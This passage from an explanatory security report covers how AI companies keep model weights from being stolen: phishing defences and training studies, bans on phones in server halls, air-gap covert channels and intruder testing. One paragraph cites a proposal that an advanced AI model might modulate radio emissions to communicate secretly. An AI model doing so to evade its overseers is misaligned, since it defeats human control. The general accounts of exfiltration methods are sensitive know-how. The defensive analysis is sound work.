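The rule depends on how well the second person checks each request. If approvers accept half of the false requests, the 1% in the table rises to about 8%. The approver should see which files would leave, how large they are and where they would go, and should confirm with a hardware key. Nobody should be able to switch the rule off alone, even with emergency access.

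**Dedicated administration computers.** The servers that hold the weights can refuse connections from any computer except a few that staff use only for administration. They then reject the attacker's request before it reaches the second administrator, because the stolen cookie comes from a different computer. The dedicated computers have no email, chat or ordinary web browsing, so a phishing message can't reach them directly.

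On-call administrators will find this inconvenient, since they have to carry a second laptop or travel to one. Some will want to control the dedicated computer remotely from their everyday laptop. The company has to forbid that, because anyone who infects the everyday laptop could then control the dedicated computer too.

### What training achieves

The best evidence on anti-phishing training comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned staff to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice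 about that particular email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. After adjusting for differences such as the choice of email, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%. For the 200 people above, that would lower the chance of the attacker succeeding at least once from 98.2% to 97.4%.

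The choice of email mattered far more. A fake notice about a password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. How recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

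The trial covered one healthcare organisation and counted clicks rather than passwords entered. Administrators at an AI facility may well click less often than hospital staff, but they have to expect more convincing messages than the trial's stock templates.

Other studies suggest that the result is not limited to one employer. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. The half who were sent to a voluntary training page after clicking later clicked more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087. Some of them seem to have taken the page as a sign that the company was protecting them. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found that training had a small benefit, but emails that merely warned of consequences worked as well. *Anti-Phishing Training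 (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reproduced the negative finding elsewhere.

Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. In the 15-month study, a short warning above a suspicious message cut clicks by about 64%. That figure may be too high, because the company put the warning only on its own test emails, so staff could learn that it always meant phishing.

The case for training people to report attacks is stronger. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of all reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and reported more when they were thanked or given other positive feedback. About 68% of their reports were correct, but software sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day from over 21,000 employees. It is less certain whether training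 increases reporting. An earlier analysis by Rozema and Davis, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), found 37% more reporting after interactive training, while Ho and colleagues did not study the effect on reporting.

Early reports help most against large campaigns. Suppose an attacker emails only ten people, as TA419 did, and each has a 22% chance of reporting the email, the rate among frequent computer users in the 15-month study. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 92%, but the chance of a report within five minutes is only about 20%. An attacker can get into an account faster than that. A report after the break-in still limits the damage, provided someone on the security team is available at any hour to delete the message from every inbox and end the affected sessions.

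### Publishing less about staff

A company can make convincing messages harder to write by publishing less about who does what. The useful steps are fairly small:

- Leave administrators and holders of emergency access off the website, public organisation charts and conference programmes.
- Describe skills in job advertisements without naming the internal systems, security products or suppliers.
- Give journalists, applicants and suppliers shared addresses instead of personal ones.
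- Ask staff with sensitive access to name their employer but not their team or project on professional profiles, and pay for a service that gets their home addresses and phone numbers removed from data brokers' lists.

Researchers build careers on published papers and talks, so many would turn down an employer who kept their names secret. A vague job advertisement attracts more unsuitable applicants and fewer good ones. Outside researchers who find a safety problem in a model need to know whom to contact, and the public has more difficulty holding a company to account when it hides its staff. Hiding names also has limited benefit, because old pages survive in archives and former colleagues talk.

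It makes sense to keep administrators out of public view, because they gain little from publicity and their logins are the most useful to a thief. Researchers can stay visible, but they then need accounts that can't copy out model weights on their own. The company should also publish an address where outsiders can check whether a message really came from its staff, since attackers may impersonate them to deceive other people.

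### Testing with simulated attacks

A company can lower its click rate by sending test emails that are easy to spot. UC San Diego Health could have reported a rate of 2% or 31% for the same staff, depending on which test email it used. NIST's *Phishing* page describes a scale for rating how hard a message is to detect, which makes results easier to compare. But even a fairly measured click rate shows only that some people click.

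How quickly someone first reports the attack and how quickly the security team then contains it matter more than the click rate. If the first report arrives after four minutes and containment takes another six, the attacker has had ten minutes. Even with a click rate of 1%, an attacker could have the whole weekend if nobody reads reports until Monday.

Tests should also cover the defences that don't depend on the recipient:

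| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Send a realistic email that leads to a relayed login page | The page obtains no usable login, and somebody reports the email quickly |
| Phone the help desk as an employee who has lost both keys | The help desk calls back on the number on file, or insists on a visit |
| Ask an employee to connect an unapproved app | The system refuses |
| Give the testers a working session from an ordinary laptop | They can't reach the weights, and an alarm goes off when they try |
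| Request a download under one administrator's name | The second administrator checks with the first and refuses |

The fourth test is the most informative because it assumes somebody has already made a mistake. The company should run it at least once at night or on a holiday, when fewer people are watching.

Badly designed phishing tests can do harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Clicking on one test email and seeing the training page that followed made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. The effect was stronger when two tests in a row used similar tricks, and it largely disappeared when the training page explained how to report a suspicious message. Testers should therefore vary the emails and show everyone who clicks where the report button is.

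Managers should not punish people who fall for phishing. An employee who has just typed a password into a fake page is often the only person who knows about the attack, and the security team needs to hear from them within minutes.

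## Keeping personal devices out of data centres

A phone carried into a server hall can record, copy or transmit without logging in to anything, so passkeys and approval rules don't prevent this. Its owner may mean no harm and may not know that the phone is infected, or may have forgotten that it was in a pocket.

### Why phones, watches and earbuds are a risk

Phones, watches and earbuds pick up sound, and phones also take pictures. Fans drown out most speech in a server hall, so phone cameras are the greater risk there. A screen of code holds perhaps 5,000 characters, so a hundred photographs, taken in a few minutes, would capture half a million, possibly enough for the main parts of a training program. Photographs of rack labels, cable routes and the positions of security cameras also help anyone planning a break-in.

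Personal devices can also store files, the one capability that lets somebody walk out with a whole model. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. Copying it over a slow USB connection of 480 megabits per second takes about 19 minutes. A USB stick works equally well. Plugging in a phone can also bring in malicious software, even if the owner only wanted to charge it. At SL4, RAND recommends removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, which helps even if somebody gets a device past the door.

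Another danger is a radio link that bypasses the company's firewalls, like the hotspot in a server rack that Bastille described. A phone can provide the same link, but only if the computer has working wireless hardware or a cable to the phone. RAND therefore also recommends removing Wi-Fi modules and antennas.

Finally, a phone or watch can receive signals from a computer that has no network connection at all.

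A rule that mentions only phones leaves gaps, because the risks differ by device:

| Device | What it records | Can it carry files? | Link to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Sound and images | Yes, often hundreds of gigabytes | Its own mobile connection |
| Smartwatch with a mobile connection | Sound | Yes, usually less than a phone | Its own mobile connection |
| Smartwatch without one | Sound | Yes, usually less than a phone | A nearby phone or Wi-Fi |
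| Earbuds | Sound | Usually not | A nearby phone |
| Basic fitness band | Movement and pulse | Barely | A nearby phone |
| USB stick | Nothing | Yes | None |

Earbuds can connect to a phone about ten metres away, so a phone in a locker just outside the door may still be close enough to relay what the earbuds pick up.

### Signals from isolated computers

An air-gapped computer still produces sound and radio waves, and software can control some of them. Malicious software could play one very high tone for a 1 and another for a 0. A phone or watch in the room could then pick up the tones, turn them back into data, and send the data out once it has a connection.

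In *SmartAttack* (2025), Mordechai Guri tested whether a smartwatch could receive data from an isolated computer. The computer's speaker played tones between 18 and 22 kilohertz, which most adults can't hear, and the watch's microphone picked them up. This worked at more than six metres and at up to 50 bits per second, though it became less reliable as the distance or speed increased. Reception also depended on the angle of the wrist, and the wearer's body could block the sound.

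Earlier studies used phones:

| Study | Source of the signal | Distance | Top speed | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AirHopper* (2014) | Radio waves from the screen's video cable | 1–7 m | 480 bits per second | Half a second |
| *Fansmitter* (2016) | Changes in fan speed | Up to 8 m | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes |
| *CASPER* (2023) | The computer's internal speaker | Up to 1.5 m | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds |
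| *SmartAttack* (2025) | A loudspeaker | More than 6 m | 50 bits per second | 5 seconds |

Sending the 70-gigabyte model at 50 bits per second would take about 355 years, so the danger is again to keys and passwords. A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted weights.

In all four studies, malicious software was already running on the isolated computer. Getting it there is the hard part, and usually requires an infected USB device, a tampered component or a dishonest insider. The phone or watch also needs software to decode the signal. An outsider would have to infect the device, while an insider could install the software on their own watch. Server halls also differ from the test conditions, because many servers have no loudspeaker and one machine's fans would be hard to pick out among thousands.

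Known attacks suggest that storage devices are a bigger problem than sound or radio signals. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security firm ESET examined 17 sets of malicious software built to attack isolated networks. All of them used USB drives to move data, and ESET found no case in which attackers had used sound or radio signals. Some such attacks may have gone unnoticed, but a company that has to choose should control storage devices before it guards against ultrasound.

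*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could itself vary a computer's radio emissions to communicate secretly, without anyone smuggling in malicious software. It offers no evidence that a model has done this, but proposes a shielded rack for the computers that run the most sensitive models. Removing speakers and keeping receivers out of the room would also help.

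### Binding rules, drafts and proposals

Only one of the main American documents on this subject is binding, and it covers government secrets rather than AI models.

| Document | Status | What it requires for personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 (2024) | Voluntary benchmark | Personal phones stay off the company network or meet its security policy |
| RAND's SL4 (2024) | Voluntary benchmark | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the place that holds the weights |
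| RAND's SL5 (2024) | Voluntary benchmark | The SL4 ban, plus frequent inspection of equipment inside the isolated network |
| SL5 Task Force standard, version 0.1 (March 2026) | Preliminary draft | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones wherever staff can reach protected information |
| NIST SP 800-239 (July 2026) | Draft, voluntary for private companies | No rule |
| US rules for SCIFs | Binding on agencies and contractors that handle this intelligence | The responsible agency decides what may enter, and must limit the risk |

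RAND's SL3 has no general ban on personal devices, but it does have a strict one for rooms where engineers can work with the weights using any code they like. The network in such a room must be isolated, and security staff must make sure that no electronic device enters or leaves. RAND warns that the ban may become harder to enforce as people carry more digital technology on their bodies.

At SL4, RAND has two rules for personal devices. The ban around the weights lists no exceptions. The rule for the company's wider network can be looser. For example, guests might never be allowed to bring a phone, and employees only by exception. The "rigorous inspections" at SL5 are checks of the equipment inside the isolated network, not searches of people. A team looks, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden additions.

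The SL5 Task Force turns RAND's top security level into building and equipment requirements. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it is a project inside an American non-profit and works with AI companies, data-centre operators and security officials. Its draft standard divides a site into Red Zones, where computers can reach protected information, and Black Zones, where they can't. The device ban covers every Red Zone, so an AI company that adopted the standard would have to ban phones from any office where researchers use the protected network, as well as from its server halls.

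The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves much of the daily procedure open, with no provisions for lockers, medical devices or searches at the door. It lets a company's own security chief certify the site, but lists whether that gives meaningful assurance as an open question.

The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its perimeter and its staff to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson also write that established standards for AI data-centre security are lacking. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, so the text may change, but the final version is unlikely to settle what people may carry inside.

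The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specification for SCIFs lets the head of an intelligence agency admit portable devices if the agency has a programme to limit the risk. Personal phones usually stay in lockers outside. In June 2023, after the airman Jack Teixeira leaked classified documents, the US Defense Secretary ordered the department to introduce systems that detect electronic devices in its SCIFs. Signs and lockers had evidently not solved the problem, despite the department's decades of experience. These rules apply to an AI company only if it handles the kind of intelligence that must be kept in a SCIF, although meeting RAND's SL5 requires equivalent protection.

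### What operators say they enforce

Microsoft publishes one of the clearest rules among the large cloud providers. According to its description of Azure's physical security, everyone passes through a full-body metal detector when entering and leaving the server floor, only approved devices may enter, and cameras watch the front and back of every rack. The stated purpose is to stop data from entering or leaving without Microsoft's knowledge, which would cover employee carelessness and ordinary theft as well as espionage.

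Google lists metal detection among its data centres' defences but does not publish a detailed rule on phones. Companies that rent space to many customers commonly let visiting technicians carry phones but restrict photography. The restriction protects other customers' confidentiality but does little about phones' sound recording, data storage or radio links.

Safety is mostly a reason to allow phones, because technicians who work alone near high-voltage equipment have to be able to call for help. An operator that bans personal phones therefore has to give them another way to call for help.

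All these descriptions come from the operators themselves, and none includes the number of devices guards find or miss. The leading AI developers appear to have published no phone rules for their own data halls and offices. Anyone judging a facility should ask for the written rule, the log of devices found and the results of the latest test.

### Zones, lockers and site phones

A company first has to decide where to ban devices. In RAND's scheme, the protected area at SL4 can be a single machine or an entire data centre, and this choice largely determines how burdensome the ban will be. For most companies, it makes sense to ban devices in the halls that hold model weights, the rooms from which administrators control them, and the few meeting rooms set aside for secret discussions. Phones can still be allowed in the lobby, the canteen and ordinary offices.

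The boundary should follow walls and doors, since a line on the floor doesn't stop sound or radio waves. Phone lockers should be outside it and not against the wall of a sensitive meeting room. They should also be well out of wireless range of any earbuds inside the boundary, or made of metal that blocks radio signals. People tend to keep talking while they collect their phones, even though there are dozens of microphones around them, so the lockers need a sign reminding them to stop.

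The number of lockers depends on how long people stay. If 300 people enter over a 12-hour day and each stays for an hour and a half, about 37 are inside at any moment:

(300 ÷ 12) × 1.5 = 37.5

A site with busy shift changes may need twice as many. A shortage gives people a reason to keep their phones.

People also break the rule when they need a phone for their work. Technicians use phones as torches and to read manuals, photograph serial numbers and call colleagues. The site should provide torches, barcode scanners, printed or locally stored manuals, and a camera that never leaves the building. Anyone who logs in with a code from a phone app needs a hardware security key instead, which is also safer.

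The simplest way to provide for calls is to put a wired telephone at the end of each row. Handheld site phones without cameras are more convenient, but they're radio transmitters and somebody could tamper with them. Under the Task Force's draft, all equipment in a Red Zone has to be wired, so a company that wants to reach SL5 later should install the cables while building the hall.

### Forgotten phones

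Suppose people enter the banned area 300 times a day, and on 0.5% of those occasions someone has forgotten to leave a device behind:

300 × 0.005 × 365 ≈ 550 devices a year

If screening at the door catches 95% of the 550 phones that staff bring to it each year, about 27 still get in, or one every two weeks. Without screening, all 550 get in, so a company that relies on a sign and a signed policy will have a phone in its server hall more than once a day, even if every member of staff is honest and careful 99.5% of the time.

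Most forgotten phones do no harm. At the infection rate iVerify found among consumer iPhones, 550 phones a year would include an infected one about once every 20 months. Screening would reduce that to about once every 34 years. The true rate could be quite different, and some of the 550 devices will be watches or earbuds rather than phones.

Guards who find forgotten phones every day are likely to believe a spy who claims to have forgotten one too. They should log every device they find, with the owner's name and the door where it was found, so that someone caught with one four times in a month stands out.

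The 95% figure is an assumption, and no screening method works equally well on every device. A metal detector should find a phone in a pocket, but it is less likely to pick out a single earbud or a memory card among belt buckles and steel-toed boots. Making people empty their pockets into a tray is slow but makes these items easier to find. The Task Force's draft requires a double set of interlocking doors at every entrance to a Red Zone, which stops a second person from slipping through while the guard is busy.

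Radio sensors inside the hall can catch some of the devices that screening at the door misses. If they detect four in five of the 27 devices missed each year, five or six will go unnoticed. With no screening at the door, the same sensors would miss about 110 a year. The sensors must be able to tell a phone inside the hall from one on the other side of the wall. They won't detect a phone that is switched off or in flight mode, which is how a careful spy will carry one.

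Someone who finds a phone in their pocket inside a data centre should be able to walk out, hand it in and report it without punishment, as they could a phishing mistake. The security team can then record how long the phone was inside and whether anyone had a sensitive conversation near it.

### Emergencies, medical devices and outsiders

An AI facility should let firefighters and paramedics in with their radios and phones. It should adopt the rule in the SCIF specification, which admits emergency crews and their equipment, with escorts as far as practical, and requires any secrets they may have seen to be dealt with afterwards. Guards should be told this in advance so that nobody delays an ambulance over a phone. Staff who evacuate can't stop at the lockers, so the assembly point needs its own telephone and a printed list of who was inside. Families also need a number they can call at any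 hour to reach someone in the hall.

A technical emergency is different, because at SL5 RAND would not let anyone connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, and would accept the system staying down. A company that wants this protection has to decide this beforehand, because an engineer facing an expensive outage will be tempted to use the nearest laptop.

Hearing aids, insulin pumps and glucose monitors often use Bluetooth, and some send their readings to the owner's phone. The company should never ask anyone to remove or switch off a device they need. Staff can register the model in advance, and a technical specialist can check what it records and transmits. The owner may be able to turn off the wireless function safely, with a doctor's advice, or use a separate medical receiver instead of a phone. If the remaining risk is too high for one room, the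 company can offer equivalent work elsewhere. In the United States, disability law generally requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, so refusing outright to accommodate a device may be illegal.

The guard only has to know that a device is approved, not why its owner needs it. Some people with implants shouldn't pass through certain detectors, so guards need another way to search them. The site also needs a photograph and serial number on file for each approved device, or a spy could use the exemption to bring in a recorder disguised as a hearing aid.

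Visitors don't need equipment, so a complete ban on their devices causes little disruption. Contractors are harder to manage because they come often and bring tools. Guo and Tomlinson note that in the largest AI data centres hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the site can't treat repair visits as rare. It can keep its own service laptops and let contractors use only those. Doing more repairs remotely, through the small management computer built into each server, would reduce the number of entries, but Guo and Tomlinson list that component among the main security weaknesses.

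A company that rents part of a building can't search other tenants' staff, whose phones may be a metre away on the other side of a wire cage. RAND considers a cloud service inadequate for SL4 unless the AI company's hardware has at least its own room. The lease should specify who may enter that room, what they may carry, and whether the landlord's technicians must follow the tenant's rule on devices.

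### The dispute over cost

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A phone ban affects all three, but RAND doesn't report how the experts divided on phones specifically.

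The staff time lost to a device ban depends on how often people enter the restricted area. If each entry takes three extra minutes, 300 entries a day add up to about 5,500 hours a year, or three full-time jobs. A ban covering the offices of 1,000 researchers who each came in four times a day, 230 days a year, would take 46,000 hours, or about 26 jobs. These estimates exclude the guards and lockers.

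Opponents worry more about drawbacks that are harder to measure. Researchers share ideas through quick messages and calls with colleagues elsewhere, and parents want their child's school to be able to reach them. A scientist who dislikes the rule can move to a competitor without one, and a company that falls behind may lose more than it would have lost to a spy. RAND's experts also disagreed about how much such measures help, so a company could accept these drawbacks and still fail to stop a determined state.

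Supporters can reply that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop attackers who already have undisclosed software flaws and people on the inside. Keeping phones out of a room removes several of these attackers' options at once, whichever flaw they have. Supporters can also argue that a restriction is much easier to introduce in a new building than in one where people have carried phones for years.

Both sides have proposed ways to limit the damage. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, without living under its restrictions until then. This timetable works for walls and cabling, but habits may take longer to change. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes separate, purpose-built sites that run finished models at SL5 and could be built with existing technology. RAND concedes that restricted physical access, limited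 connectivity and fixed software make these sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The case for banning personal devices is strong in server halls. Few people work there, they can do their jobs with site equipment, and a single copied file could contain the whole model. The case is weaker for entire research offices, where the burden of a ban is many times greater. But research methods leak mainly through speech, so a company that fears losing them needs some restrictions in its offices too. A few phone-free meeting rooms provide much of the benefit of a full ban, if people use them for sensitive conversations. A company that expects its staff to ignore those rooms has a stronger case for banning phones from the whole floor.

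### What a ban cannot do

Banning phones from a room protects only the conversations held inside it. Staff collect their phones from the lockers when they leave, and an infected phone can then record a call two engineers make from the car, their conversation over dinner or a meeting that continues in a café. After eight hours without messages, people are also likely to start talking about work as soon as they get their phones back. Only the habits of staff protect these conversations.

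Banning personal devices still leaves the building's own microphones in place. Laptops, conference phones and cameras can all record, so the Task Force's draft bans video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones along with personal devices. Rooms also need technical sweeps, because checks at the door won't find a bug that is already inside.

A ban on devices also doesn't stop people from taking information out in their heads or on paper. A researcher can remember a new training method, and a 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters, which fit on a scrap of paper that no metal detector will find.

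### Testing with intruders

The way to find out whether a ban works is to pay people to break it. RAND includes tests of physical access at SL3, and at SL4 it wants testers with a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services. For personal devices, the testers should try at least the following:

- carry a phone in a pocket, a watch under a sleeve and a memory card in a wallet
- enter with a phone in flight mode, then switch on its radio inside
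- arrive as a contractor who insists on using their own laptop
- claim a medical exemption that isn't on file
- follow an employee through the door
- leave a harmless transmitter in the hall and time how long it takes someone to find it

A handful of successes proves little. If the door catches only 85% of devices, it will still catch ten out of ten in about one series of tests in five. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95%, the company needs 59 attempts in a row without a miss:

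0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

The attempts in that count should all use the same type of device, because detecting 59 phones doesn't show whether earbuds would be detected. Over a year, 59 attempts is just over one a week.

At SL4, RAND also recommends two tests from inside the data centre. In the first, the company places harmless software on the machines that hold the weights, and the software keeps trying to contact the internet. If it succeeds, the machines have a connection they shouldn't, perhaps through a forgotten cable or someone's hotspot. In the second, a separate team starts from the same machines and looks by hand for ways to get information out. Both tests cover the case where someone has already brought a phone inside.

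The testers need written permission and a phone number that guards can call to confirm who they are, because an armed guard may use force against someone who appears to be an intruder. The company should schedule some attempts at night, at shift changes and during a busy repair. In at least one attempt, a senior executive should walk up to the door holding a phone and say there is no time to put it in the locker.
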